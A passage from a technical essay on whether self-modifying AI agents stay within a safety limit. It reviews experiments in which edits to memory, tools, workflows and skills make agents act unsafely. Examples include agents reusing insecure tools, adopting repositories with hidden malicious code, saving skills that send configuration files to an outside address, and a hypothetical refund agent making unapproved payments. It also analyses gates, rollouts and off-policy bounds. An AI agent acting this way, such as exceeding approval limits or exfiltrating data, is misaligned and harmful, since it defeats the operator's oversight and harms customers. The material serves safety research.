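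Mitigations have helped somewhat. Shao and colleagues added a line to the prompt describing memories as references for an independent decision. This cut SE-Agent's rate of successful attacks from 20.6% to 13.1%, with no loss on the software problems, and cut the average unsafe rate in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. In MemEvoBench, giving Gemini-2.5-Pro web search and a tool for correcting memories cut its first-round rate on plain questions from 67% to 19%. A shop with a limit of 0.5% would still need far lower rates.

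### Tools

Flaws in a tool can cause no harm until a later task triggers them. Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks around known security weaknesses. In one pair, the agent first unpacks a harmless archive and may save the program it wrote to do so. It then has to unpack another archive, which might contain a file whose path leads outside the target folder, and a program that doesn't check the path would overwrite a system file. Of the eight models tested, Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with the second task going wrong in 56% of cases, and GPT-4o did worst, at 76%.

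In about half of these failures the saved program was insecure, and in the rest the program was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. A gate that inspected only the new code would have missed the second kind. The refund agent's batch program could fail in either way, depending on whether the cap on the total belongs in the program or in the step that calls it.

The experiment has no comparison in which the agent does the second task without a saved tool. Language models often write insecure code from scratch too, so it isn't clear how many of the failures came from reuse. The agent's instructions also encouraged it to build tools, with the promise that helpful ones "will be rewarded".

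An agent can also adopt tools that other people wrote. Shao and colleagues had a language model hide malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, which produced 371 samples, and then asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The model that refused most often did so 7.3% of the time, and those that refused least did so once in 371 attempts. But the researchers had instructed the models to "mainly read the readme file instead of the code", so the low detection rate is much less surprising. When the researchers explicitly asked for a safety assessment, refusals rose from 7.3% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. For tools that an agent writes itself, the researchers recommend scanning the code before adoption and checking it again at each reuse, but they didn't test either measure.

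### Workflows and the ensemble step

Shao and colleagues started AFlow with a one-step workflow in which Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer. AFlow revised the workflow for 20 rounds on programming exercises, and accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. The winning workflow looked innocuous: the model wrote three answers independently, and an ensemble step picked one. On the 160 malicious requests, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

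The ensemble step tended to select the most detailed answer. In one example, it selected an answer with working code for communicating with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message simulating the communication.

As a rough estimate, suppose the model refuses a request with probability r on each of three independent attempts, and the ensemble step selects a refusal only when all three attempts are refusals. The workflow then refuses with probability r³, which for r = 0.363 is 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a request once will tend to refuse it again, so part of the drop probably has another cause. If attempts were independent, a step that always selected a refusal when one was available would raise the refusal rate to about 74%.

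The refund agent could exceed its limit in this way. Suppose the model stays the same but the new workflow drafts three plans for each task, and each plan breaks the constraint with probability 0.2%, as in the starting version. If the ensemble step picks the plan that settles the claim fastest, and the plans that skip approval are always the fastest, the violation rate rises to 1 − 0.998³, or about 0.6%.

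Shao and colleagues added an instruction to the ensemble step to avoid unsafe solutions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell only from 83.1% to 77.5%, and refusals rose from 5.6% to 13.1%. They concede that such a fix depends on someone first finding the step that causes the problem.

They also gave the same model a memory built from programming exercises. Successful attacks rose by 29 points with the new workflow and by 22 with the memory, so they concluded that the model was more susceptible to the workflow edit. But refusals fell by 31 points with the workflow and by 34 with the memory, so which edit had the larger effect depends on the measure.

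### Skills

Many recent agents store skills, which are reusable procedures for tasks such as publishing a post or cleaning up a folder. Adding a plain-text skill works like a memory edit, and if the skill includes a program, adding it is also a tool edit.

A greedy gate, which accepts updates on performance alone, can let safety decline steadily while performance improves. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) in effect tested such a gate in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* A language model proposed revisions to a skill library, and the researchers selected among them by performance on harmless validation tasks. After 100 steps, accuracy on harmless tasks had risen by 9.6 points on average. The rate of unsafe actions on harmful requests had risen by 4.9 points, with increases for all five models on both benchmarks. The initial libraries had already made agents less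 safe than they were without skills, as did libraries written by human experts.

Of 151 harmful requests that agents had handled safely without skills, 50 led to an unsafe action with them, while only 11 of the 165 handled unsafely without skills became safe. In 24 of the 50, the agent broke a rule but failed to complete the harmful task, so a test that counted only completed harm would have missed them.

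*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied skills that agents learn from malicious tasks. In its example, a user asks a coding agent to send local configuration files to an outside address whenever someone saves code, and to store this as the team's standard procedure. Much later, someone asks for the standard setup, and the agent sends the files again. Each task began in a fresh environment, and only the skill library carried over. All 21 combinations of an agent and a learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session with only harmless tasks.

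They also tested a defence that removes unsafe passages when the agent writes a skill and ranks risky skills lower at retrieval. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. A skill that the defence cannot repair still enters the library, with its risk recorded, so the defence isn't quite a gate.

### Do stronger models degrade less?

The best evidence is a February 2026 report by Liu, Yu and colleagues, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which repeated the memory and tool experiments with 11 newer models. The memory test again had 40 cases in the same four fields. The comparison with each developer's earlier model is mixed:

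| Developer | Earlier model | Unsafe cases | Newer model | Unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 of 40 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 40 |
| Google | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 39 of 40 | Gemini-3-Pro | 31 of 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 14 of 40 | GPT-5.2 | 25 of 40 |

The two experiments may not be fully comparable, because ten of the eleven models in the newer one acted unsafely in 40% to 80% of the sales cases even without memory, whereas Shao and colleagues found no unsafe behaviour without it. The service cases show the effect of memory more clearly, since the same ten models acted unsafely in at most 10% of them without memory and at least 90% with it. They still acted unsafely in at least 70% when the prompt included a warning.

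Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the exception, but its result doesn't carry over to tools. It reused tools unsafely in 40% of test cases, while the other models ranged from 24% to 56%. Liu and colleagues give the rate before self-improvement as zero by definition, since they count only unsafe reuse of saved tools. When projects contained hidden malicious code, all 11 models went ahead in 82% to 95% of cases. A safety reminder reduced this to 3% for Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to 21% for GPT-5.2, but only from 88% to 87% for Kimi-K2. Some strong models can evidently find such code but don't look for it unless asked.

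Self-modification can also make an agent slightly safer. Liu and colleagues let agents rewrite their own core instructions for 48 hours while they took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 attacks with hidden commands on each. The attacks succeeded less often on all four. The largest drop was from 53% to 33%, and the two smallest were one attack each. This is probably because about a third of the most popular posts were about safety, so an agent that learned from a different forum might have become less safe.

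None of this settles the matter for the strongest current models. The skill experiments from later in 2026 used small or inexpensive ones.

### Selection, hostile inputs and sample sizes

These experiments expose agents to harm in quite different ways, and none used a gate that rejected candidates for failing a safety test.

| Experiment | Where the hostile or misleading material was | Sample | What decided which edits stayed |
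|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent's memory (Shao and colleagues) | Only in the final test | 160 requests | The agent's own summaries |
| Misleading service and sales records (Shao and colleagues) | In the memory, written by people | 40 cases | The researchers |
| Tool reuse (Shao and colleagues) | In the second task | 25 pairs of tasks | The agent |
| Outside code (Shao and colleagues) | In the code | 371 projects | The agent's willingness to refuse |
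| AFlow (Shao and colleagues) | Only in the final test | 160 requests | Score on programming exercises |
| MemEvoBench | In the memory, tool outputs and ratings | 108 and 83 cases | An automatic rule that stored every response |
| Skill revision (Zhang, Shen and colleagues) | Only in the final test | 101 and 150 pairs of requests | Score on harmless tasks |
| Skills from malicious tasks (Mao and colleagues) | In 9 of every 21 tasks | 525 tasks in 25 episodes | The learning method |

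The experiments that used hostile material only in the final test are the most worrying for an ordinary business, since nobody had to attack the learning process. But they measure how agents respond to harmful requests, and most of the refund agent's customers make legitimate ones. A jump from 1% to 21% on requests for malware can't be used to predict the violation rate on normal work.

The samples are also far too small to test a limit of 0.5%. A rate of 40% in 25 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 61%. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect record in 40 cases only rules out, at 95% confidence, rates above about 7% on cases like these.

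### Edits compared with a gradient step

Harness edits differ from gradient steps (single adjustments of the model's weights during training) in several ways that matter for a per-update guarantee.

| | Gradient step | Memory edit | Tool edit | Workflow edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The trainer can measure and limit the change in action probabilities | Often a few sentences, with no built-in measure of the change in behaviour | Anything from one line of code to a whole outside project | Anything from one reworded prompt to a new sequence of steps |
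| Reach | Potentially every task, because all tasks share the weights | Tasks for which the harness retrieves the text | Tasks in which the model calls the tool | Every task that passes through the changed steps |
| Reversibility | Restoring saved weights also discards all later training | Deleting the text is easy, but later notes based on it remain | Deleting the program is easy, but other tools may depend on it and selection tends to keep it | Restoring the old code is easy, but files that the new steps created remain |
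| New actions | None; existing actions become more or less likely | None, though a very rare action can become common | Yes | None without a new tool, though the edit can remove a check or combine existing actions in a new way |

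## Does a small edit mean a small change in behaviour?

Premise 1 is that a small edit changes the agent's behaviour only a little. Whether this is true depends on how one measures "small". Constrained policy optimization limits the change in action probabilities, but a person reviewing a harness edit sees how much text or code is new.

### Three distances

The text distance between two versions is the number of words or lines inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one harness into the other. The action distance is the total variation distance between the versions' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the old version visits. The outcome distance is measured over whole tasks. For the refund agent, it is the difference between the two versions' violation rates.

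A small action distance guarantees a small outcome distance. Suppose the action distance is at most α at each of T steps. Imagine both versions working on the same task side by side, with their random choices matched so that they pick different actions as rarely as their probabilities allow. The probability that they diverge anywhere in the task is then at most Tα, and the outcome can differ only if they diverge. Therefore

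|J_C(π_new) − J_C(π_old)| ≤ T · α.

Over 20 steps, an action distance of 1% between an agent's old and new versions allows the violation rate to change by up to 20 percentage points. A large action distance can also leave the violation rate unchanged, as it can when an agent starts greeting its customers differently.

No such inequality connects the text distance to the other two. Suppose the refund agent adds the seven-word sentence "Finish every request in your first reply" to its general instructions. The harness puts these instructions before every call to the model, so the sentence can change the action probabilities in every state. The agent may stop asking for photos and stop waiting for managers. If it instead splits its workflow program into twelve files and renames every variable, thousands of lines change, but the same prompts reach the model and its outputs trigger the same actions,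 so the action distance and the outcome distance are both zero.

### What single lines do

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, measured how real edits to coding agents' skill files affected the agents' behaviour. They selected revisions in which a maintainer had added a rule, such as "run this command first", and wrote requests to which the rule applied. Across 16 models, compliance with the new rule rose by 41 percentage points on average. Most revisions also changed other lines, so the researchers tested the parts separately on four of the models. Adding only the rule's line produced about two thirds of the effect, while adding unrelated text that lengthened the file as much as the full revision did had no detectable effect. Revisions that changed only prose or examples changed compliance with existing rules by 1.7 percentage points.

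Deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 points. Deleting a duplicate lowered compliance by 12 points even though the rule remained elsewhere in the file, but this figure rests on only 27 cases. Adding a rule also affected requests that didn't need it, where six models used the rule's command or file path 2 to 6 points more often. This is harmless for most rules, but the refund agent's starting version is only 0.3 points from its limit.

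The researchers got these figures by checking single answers for the right string. The effect was still large in tasks with several steps, where four agents took the required action 16 to 36 percentage points more often after the revision, which may be one line long.

Even an edit that preserves meaning can change behaviour. In *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword skills without changing what they prescribed. The rewording flipped the outcome of 13% to 23% of tasks, while two runs with identical skills differed on 6% to 8%. In one of their six settings, success fell from 76.9% to 64.3%, lower than with deliberately misleading skills. They had trained these models together with the skills, so a model that has never trained on a particular wording may well be less sensitive to changes in it.

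The same edit can also affect one model and not another. In investment simulations, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested a system prompt that explicitly requires the agent to use its entire budget. GPT-5-Mini went from imperfect to consistent adherence, while the other models changed little, with Gemini 2.5 Flash doing slightly worse. A text distance that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

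### Limits on the size of an edit

Several methods nevertheless limit how much the text can change in one update. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) treats a skill document like the weights of a neural network. A language model proposes edits that each add, delete or replace a passage, and a "textual learning rate" caps how many take effect in one step. The cap is four by default and falls to two later in the run. The new document is kept only if it scores strictly higher than the old one on held-out tasks.

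The cap seems to matter less than the name suggests. With caps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, accuracy on spreadsheet tasks was 77.5%, 77.5%, 78.2%, 73.6% and 78.2%. With no cap it was 75.7%, higher than with a cap of eight. The cap counts edits, so the seven-word sentence would use up one of the four allowed edits.

*SkillAdam* (2026) adjusts the limit to observed results. It scores the same tasks before and after an edit and computes the variance of the score changes. With V for a weighted average of recent variances, the next edit budget is

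b_base · (1 − V / V_max),

rounded down and never below a set minimum. If recent edits helped some tasks and hurt others, the next edit has to be smaller. This is a sensible way to avoid erratic progress, but it could miss violations completely. An edit that lowers every score by the same amount has a variance of zero, and so does an edit that makes the agent skip approvals without affecting any score.

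Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, tested both methods on long tasks. The resulting skills scored from 11.1 points below to 6.4 points above the hand-written skill they started from. The largest drop amounts to only six of 54 runs, so part of it may be chance. Mao and colleagues also tested SkillOpt in their experiments with malicious tasks. SkillOpt raised the share of malicious tasks that the agent Hermes completed from 44% to 66%, but lowered Codex's share from 65% to 56%. It wrote some unsafe skills on all four agents, though none caused harm in the later session with harmless tasks.

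Other methods use looser versions of the same idea. *MOSCOPT* (2026) instructs the editing model to keep its changes local, and *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) describes the link between text edits and trust regions as a "structural analogy". *SKILL-KD* (2026) shows that local edits can cause harm even when each passes validation. In one case, an edit that fixed a real failure weakened a calculation rule that had worked before.

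None of these limits appears to come with a proven bound on violations. Proving one from text size alone seems infeasible, because the proof would need a constant that caps how much behaviour can change per word. A seven-word edit could move the refund agent's violation rate from 0.2% to almost any value.

### Limits on the measured change

Methods that change weights can limit the action distance directly. *TROLL* (2025) adjusts the new probabilities of every output token until their divergence from the old ones is below a threshold. *STABLE* (2025) measures the effect of a proposed weight change, for example by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and shrinks or rejects the change if the effect exceeds a budget.

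Making a text edit smaller doesn't guarantee a smaller change in behaviour. Removing one word from "Never pay without approval" leaves "pay without approval", which reverses the rule. A gate can still measure how much behaviour changed by running both versions of the agent on the same tasks, and reject an edit that changed it too much.

Such a measurement has to allow for the agent's own randomness. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) repeatedly ran an unchanged agent for financial research and found that the results on 15 to 28 of the test's criteria changed between consecutive runs. Two of these runs scored 116 and 109, and a later edit was adopted for a gain of seven, the same as the difference between them. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) therefore counts a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between runs of the same agent.

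Average scores can also hide changes that cancel out. In one setting tested by Feng and colleagues, the rewording moved the success rate by less than a point, from 52.4% to 51.5%, but about 17% of tasks changed outcome, twice as many as between identical runs. Counting changes task by task reveals them, and a gate can do this for tasks that the incumbent already solved. But with random variation of several percent, tests of ordinary size would not detect a 0.3-point difference in the violation rate.

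### What a new tool does to the bound

A new tool causes a problem even for someone who knows every action probability. The trust region uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in a state s is

D_KL(π_new ‖ π_old) = Σ_a π_new(a | s) · log( π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ).

The old refund agent had no batch-refund program, so π_old is zero for that action. If the new version calls the program with probability q, the sum contains q · log(q/0), which is infinite even if q is one in a million. The new version is therefore outside every trust region of finite size.

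The infinity comes from the choice of measure, since the divergence is finite when the two policies are swapped. If the other actions all become less likely in the same proportion, it equals −log(1 − q), where q is the probability of using the new tool. For q = 1%, that is about 0.01. Total variation distance is finite in both directions. Suppose the old version pays item by item with probability 70% and asks a question with probability 30%, while the new version uses the batch program with probability 20%, pays item by item with 50% and asks with 30%. The distance is ½ · (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2, which equals q. If the new version instead pays item by item with probability 75% and asks with 5%, the distance is ½ · (0.2 + 0.05 + 0.25) = 0.25. In general, the distance equals q plus any probability that the old actions gain, so it is never below q.

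Achiam and colleagues first prove their bound in terms of total variation, so one can write it down for the new tool. But the bound also needs the cost advantage of calling the batch program. The old version never called that program, so its log contains no information about this cost advantage, however many tasks it covers.

The shop can still reason from the worst case. Suppose that no old action becomes more likely in any state. Any sequence of events without the new tool is then at most as probable as before, so violations without the tool can't become more frequent. If the agent uses the tool in a share u of its tasks, and a share c of those contain a violation, then

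J_C(π_new) ≤ J_C(π_old) + u · c.

If the shop knows nothing about c, it has to assume c = 1, and the refund agent may use the tool in at most 0.3% of its tasks. If the shop shows by testing that c is at most 6%, the agent may use the tool in up to 5% of its tasks.

The assumption about old actions may not hold, because the harness usually describes each available tool in the prompt, and that text can change what the agent does even when it never calls the tool. The shop can avoid this problem by making the tool available in only a small, random share of tasks. The same approach works for any edit.

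### Gradual rollout as a bound

In a gradual rollout, the harness sends a randomly chosen fraction p of tasks to the candidate and the rest to the incumbent. If the two versions share no state, the overall violation rate is exactly

J_overall = (1 − p) · J_old + p · J_new.

For a candidate whose rate is above the limit d, the overall rate stays within the limit as long as

p ≤ (d − J_old) / (J_new − J_old).

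In the worst case, the candidate breaks the constraint on every task. For the refund agent, this means p ≤ 0.003/0.998, or about 0.3%. Out of 10,000 tasks, the candidate gets 30 and makes an unapproved payment in each. The incumbent makes about 20 more, reaching the limit of 50.

This is the form of premise 1 that holds. The violation rate can rise by at most p, however large the edit is and whatever new tools it contains. The shop can also make the fraction p as small as it likes, a kind of control that editing text doesn't offer.

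Knowing more about the candidate allows a larger fraction:

| Candidate's violation rate is at most | Largest fraction of tasks |
|---|---|
| 100% (nothing known) | 0.3% |
| 20% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 37.5% |
| 0.5% | 100% |

The bound also depends on the incumbent's rate. If that rate were 0.4% instead of 0.2%, the worst-case fraction would fall to 0.1%. If it were already at the limit, the fraction for an unknown candidate would be zero.

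A rollout bounds the shop's overall violation rate, but customers who get the candidate may face a much higher one. This is a weaker guarantee than keeping every adopted version within the limit. A rollout also doesn't show that the candidate is fit to take over, although it does produce evidence. If all 30 tasks go well, the shop can rule out violation rates above 9.5% at 95% confidence, and could then raise the candidate's fraction to about 3.2%. Each increase adds another chance of error.

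### When the versions share a memory

The formula assumes that the incumbent's violation rate stays at 0.2% while the candidate is running. A shared memory can break this assumption. Suppose the candidate handles its 30 tasks without a violation, but during one of them it stores the note about settling trusted customers' claims at once. The incumbent reads the note, and its own violation rate rises to 1%. The overall rate is then 0.997 × 1%, or about 1%, which is twice the limit, even though the candidate handled only 0.3% of the tasks. In principle, one note could raise the incumbent's rate to 100%, so no value of p above zero is safe.

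Stored material can spread harm quickly. Mao and colleagues varied how many malicious tasks an agent learned from before it started a new session with harmless ones. Averaged over two combinations of agent and learning method, harm in the new session was 16% with no malicious tasks, 35% after three and 41% after nine. The same agent wrote and read the skills in these experiments, but an incumbent that reads a candidate's notes would be exposed in the same way.

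The shop can make the formula hold again by giving the candidate its own copy of the memory and of the file of stored approvals, and keeping whatever it writes to them away from the incumbent. Customers can also carry information between versions, for example when the candidate promises a refund and the customer asks the incumbent for it a week later. Assigning each customer to a single version is therefore safer, with p still measured as a share of tasks. The drawback is that neither version learns from the other's work during the rollout.

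### Mixing actions instead of tasks

Thomas and colleagues also combine an old and a new policy, but they do it separately for every action:

μ(a | s) = α · π_new(a | s) + (1 − α) · π_old(a | s).

If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixed policy takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7, whatever the new policy does. Mixing limits the search to policies near the old one, so the search is less likely to find a policy that looks good only by chance in a small set of records. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on one part of the records and checks on the rest, selects α. The guarantee still comes from the separate safety test.

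The rollout formula doesn't apply to such a mixture. With α = 0.3% and 20 steps, the new policy chooses at least one action in about 5.8% of tasks (1 − 0.997²⁰). One bad action can cause a violation, so keeping the worst case within 0.3 points would require an α of about 0.015%.

Even a mixture of two safe versions can be unsafe. Suppose one version of the refund agent adds up a customer's items and then pays without another check. The other skips the addition because it always pays through a corrected batch program that checks the total itself. If the second version chooses the opening step and the first version makes the payment, neither checks the total.

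## Can records of the old version predict the new one?

Premise 2 is that records of the old version's work predict the new version's violation rate. If it held, a gate could evaluate an edit from the log alone, without running the candidate and risking a mistaken payment. The usual method, importance weighting, reweights the records to match the new version, so it works only for behaviour that the log contains.

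### Why missing behaviour looks safe

Let X be any quantity that is never negative, such as a cost, or a return scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let p_old(τ) and p_new(τ) be the two versions' probabilities of producing a trajectory τ, and w = p_new/p_old its weight. Over the old version's tasks, the average of wX is

E[wX] = Σ p_old(τ) · (p_new(τ) / p_old(τ)) · X(τ) = Σ p_new(τ) · X(τ),

where the sums include only trajectories with p_old(τ) > 0. The true average for the new version also includes trajectories that the old version could never produce. The estimate is too low by exactly their contribution.

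Thomas and colleagues mention this underestimate in a footnote. It is harmless for their purpose because they need a lower bound on return, like the one Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) compute from other policies' trajectories in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. An estimate that is too low makes such a bound more cautious, and at worst, they reject a good policy. If X instead measures constraint violations, the same error makes a dangerous candidate look safe.

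Suppose the refund agent's candidate uses the new batch-refund program in 10% of tasks, whatever the request, and makes an unapproved payment in 20% of those. In the other 90% of tasks, it behaves like the old version, which has a violation rate of 0.2%. The candidate's true rate is 2% + 0.18% = 2.18%, more than four times the limit. But the log contains no tasks that use the batch program, so the estimate leaves out the 2 percentage points they contribute. Every logged task has a weight of 0.9, so the 20 violations among the 10,000 tasks count as 18. The resulting estimate of 0.18% makes the candidate look slightly safer than the old version. A log of a million tasks would narrow the confidence interval but leave the same error.

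### Counting unseen behaviour as violation

The average weight reveals how much is missing. E[w] is the share of the new version's behaviour that the old version could also have produced, and 1 − E[w] is the share that it couldn't. If the cost of a task lies between 0 and 1, the unseen share can add at most 1 − E[w] to the expected cost. Therefore

J_C(π_new) ≤ E[wC] + (1 − E[w]).

In the example, the bound is 0.18% + 10% = 10.18%. It is valid but about 20 times the limit and nearly five times the true rate. With this bound, the shop could approve the batch program only if the agent used it in at most 0.3% of tasks, the same share that a rollout allows for a completely unknown candidate.

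The right-hand side equals 1 − E[w(1 − C)]. Defining the return as one minus the cost is therefore safe, because a missing task then contributes a return of zero, the same as a violation.

A popular variant of importance weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which makes the estimate less noisy but hides the gap in the data. Here it gives 18/9,000 = 0.2%, as if tasks with the new program were as safe as all the others. The average weight of 0.9 was the only sign of missing data, and dividing by the sum of the weights cancels it out.

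### Rare behaviour

A language model gives almost any text some probability, so an edit to a prompt or a memory usually makes rare behaviour common rather than introducing behaviour that had no chance of occurring before. In that case the estimate is correct on average over many logs, but the shop has only one log.

Suppose the old version takes a certain shortcut in one task out of 10,000, the candidate takes it in 10% of tasks, and the shortcut leads to a violation 20% of the time. A log of 10,000 tasks from the old version has an 82% chance of containing no such violation, in which case the estimate of the candidate's violation rate is 2 percentage points too low. If the log contains one, that record has a weight of 1,000 and adds 10 points to the estimate.

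Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, ran into this problem with single answers to 4,961 chatbot prompts. They compared five policies, including a clone, one with a re-engineered prompt and one that was deliberately unhelpful. A common check on importance weights is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative. Stabilising the weights raised this number from under 1% of the log to over 80%. Yet picking the better of two policies from the reweighted records worked only 47% of the time, which is about chance. Using fresh answers from each policy, scored by a calibrated automatic judge, worked 94% of the time.

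The log contained too little of what the new policies typically wrote, even though the weights seemed fine. For policies that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers were typical of the new policy. Landesberg and Narayan recommend at least 70% before relying on logs, and only near-clones of the old policy reached that. Two identical policies should give a raw effective sample size of 100%, but even the clone reached only 26% because the computed probabilities of the logged texts were unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan expect reweighting to still work for short outputs, near-clones and simple choices between tools.

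### Long tasks

Weights multiply over the steps of a task, so a ratio of 1.1 per step becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, after 100 steps.

A small edit can produce such a weight. Suppose the old version follows the shop's standard procedure with probability 90% at each step, and a clearer prompt raises this to 99%. The new version then follows the procedure through all 100 steps in 37% of tasks. The old version does so in about one task in 37,600, so a log of 10,000 tasks most likely contains no such run, even though both versions choose from the same actions. The log's effective sample size is about two, which means its 10,000 records are about as informative as two tasks run by the new version.

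With 20 steps, they would be worth about 1,800, which is much better. But a language model's actions are texts, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), each given the tokens before it. If a refund task takes 2,000 tokens of output, a ratio of only 1.005 per token can give a weight of about 21,500.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured weights on four benchmarks of multi-step tasks, including online shopping, and found that they spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The old and new policies were differently trained models, so the changes were larger than a typical harness edit. The paper also mixed random actions into the new policies in different proportions and tested whether methods that use only logs could rank the resulting policies.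 Plain importance sampling had an average rank correlation of −0.61, where 1 is the correct order and −1 is the exact reverse.

Their own method, which trains a simulator on the logs and then runs the new agent in it step by step, averaged +0.82. This is promising for choosing among candidates, but five of the six comparisons involved only five policies each, and the method has no bound on its total error. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best candidate's violation rate is below 0.5%. A simulator trained on the shop's log would also have no examples of what the batch program does.

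A simpler approach replays recorded tasks and checks which action the new version would choose at each step. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, points out that this kind of test assumes that observations are fixed and that the agent stays on the recorded path. The paper's improved test keeps the model's own reasoning in the history while its actions match the record, but returns to the recorded path when they don't. Replay could show that the refund agent would skip an approval at step 6, but not how the customer would have responded to a different message at step 3.

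Old records are more useful for narrower questions. In *When Does Action Credit Need Updating?*, Yang and Huang (2026) study agents whose policy changes while their tools stay the same. One of their examples is a retail agent that can check either the order status or the refund eligibility first. Old records still show which choice is better if the update changes the difference in value between the two choices by less than the original difference. In less clear cases, their method corrects the old estimate by adding up the changes at each step instead of multiplying the ratios. This avoids enormous weights but ignores how the changes combine. After 100 steps at a ratio of 1.1, the weight is 11 instead of 13,800. If the comparison is still unclear, the agent collects new data.

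On 360 new test tasks, this cut the average number of new tool steps to 286, from 472 under a simpler rule, with almost no loss in decision quality. Yang and Huang don't claim a distribution-free guarantee for their error margins. Errors that affect both choices equally cancel out when the two are compared, but not when a gate compares one violation rate with a fixed limit.

### Staying close to the recorded behaviour

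Another way to use the records is to restrict the new version to behaviour they cover. SPIBB does this by copying the old policy wherever records are scarce, so it would never use a new tool. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can take rarely recorded actions less often than the old policy but never more often, so it wouldn't use a new tool either. This variant lacks the safety theorem but did better in most of their experiments.

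If the state includes the whole prompt, a memory edit that adds a note to the prompt creates states without records. SPIBB then copies the old policy in all of these states, so the note has no effect.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use a more flexible restriction. They start with a safe policy π_0, whose expected loss is at most a chosen tolerance α, and a new policy π_t, optimised in any way. The agent then follows a capped policy,

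π^(β)(a | x) ∝ min( π_t(a | x), β · π_0(a | x) ),

where x is the situation, a is the action, and ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Before rescaling, no action can be more than β times as likely as under the safe policy. The smallest useful β gives the safe policy back, and a very large β gives the new one.

In a simple example, each refund task is a single action. The old version makes an unapproved payment in 0.2% of tasks and the new one in 2%, a ratio of 10. With β = 2.3, the cap reduces the 2% to 0.46%, and rescaling raises that to about 0.47%.

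#### Choosing the cap

The method chooses β from the safe policy's records, each labelled with its loss L_i between 0 and B. It tries values of β from the smallest upwards. For each one, it weights every record by w_i, the probability of its action under the capped policy divided by that under the safe policy. It also adds an imaginary next task with the highest possible weight, w_max, and the worst possible loss. The estimated risk is

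R(β) = ( Σ w_i · L_i + w_max · B ) / ( Σ w_i + w_max ).

The search stops at the first β where R(β) exceeds α and keeps the last value that passed. With the refund agent's 10,000 tasks and 20 violations, R is 0.49% at β = 2.3 and 0.51% at β = 2.4, so the method chooses 2.3 from a grid with steps of 0.1. If no β passes, the safe policy stays in use. Because of the imaginary task, the shop needs at least 199 records to get R down to 0.5%, even if the log has no violations.

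Searching many candidates usually favours those that look safe by luck, but the theorem for conformal policy control applies to the β that the search selects.

#### Acting under the cap

Rescaling would require a sum over all possible texts. Rejection sampling avoids this. The harness draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability

min( 1, β · π_0(a | x) / π_t(a | x) ),

and otherwise draws again. In the example, it accepts every harmless task and 23% of those with a violation. When β is small, it is more efficient to draw from the safe policy and accept with probability min(1, π_t/(β · π_0)).

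This works only if the harness can discard an action before it takes effect. It can discard a drafted message, but not a finished task in which the money has already left the account, so the refund agent would have to apply the cap separately at each step. But the guarantee assumes the distribution of situations stays the same, and the situation at step 5 depends on what the agent did at steps 1 to 4.

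#### The guarantee

The theorem states that the expected loss of the capped policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when a different record is left out of the calibration data. The cap makes such a bound possible because a 1% change in β changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%. But the theorem doesn't supply a value for ε. With B = 1 and α = 0.5%, an ε of 0.01 would add a full percentage point, twice the shop's limit.

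The guarantee also holds only on average over possible logs and situations, so an unlucky log can still lead to a version whose rate exceeds the limit. High-confidence policy improvement bounds the probability of this, but it can only accept or reject a candidate, while conformal policy control can make an unsafe candidate usable.

The theorem assumes exact weights. After several updates, computing them would require summing over all possible orderings of the data. Prinster and colleagues therefore treat the earlier policies as a single mixture and estimate w_max from samples.

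#### The experiments

The medical experiment tested the calibration method without the cap on a policy. It used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,850 medical questions, with each answer split into separate claims. The method chose a confidence threshold for keeping claims, to limit the share of kept claims that were false. For 20 tolerances between 0.5% and 10%, the average false share over 25 random splits of the data was at or below the tolerance. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods did.

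The other two experiments used the cap. In one, a learner chose ten new training examples, one at a time, from data on robot arms, aircraft noise or medical spending. It preferred examples it was uncertain about, and an artificial constraint often ruled these out. With a tolerance of 20%, the method kept violations at the target while prediction error fell, in some cases below the level reached without the cap.

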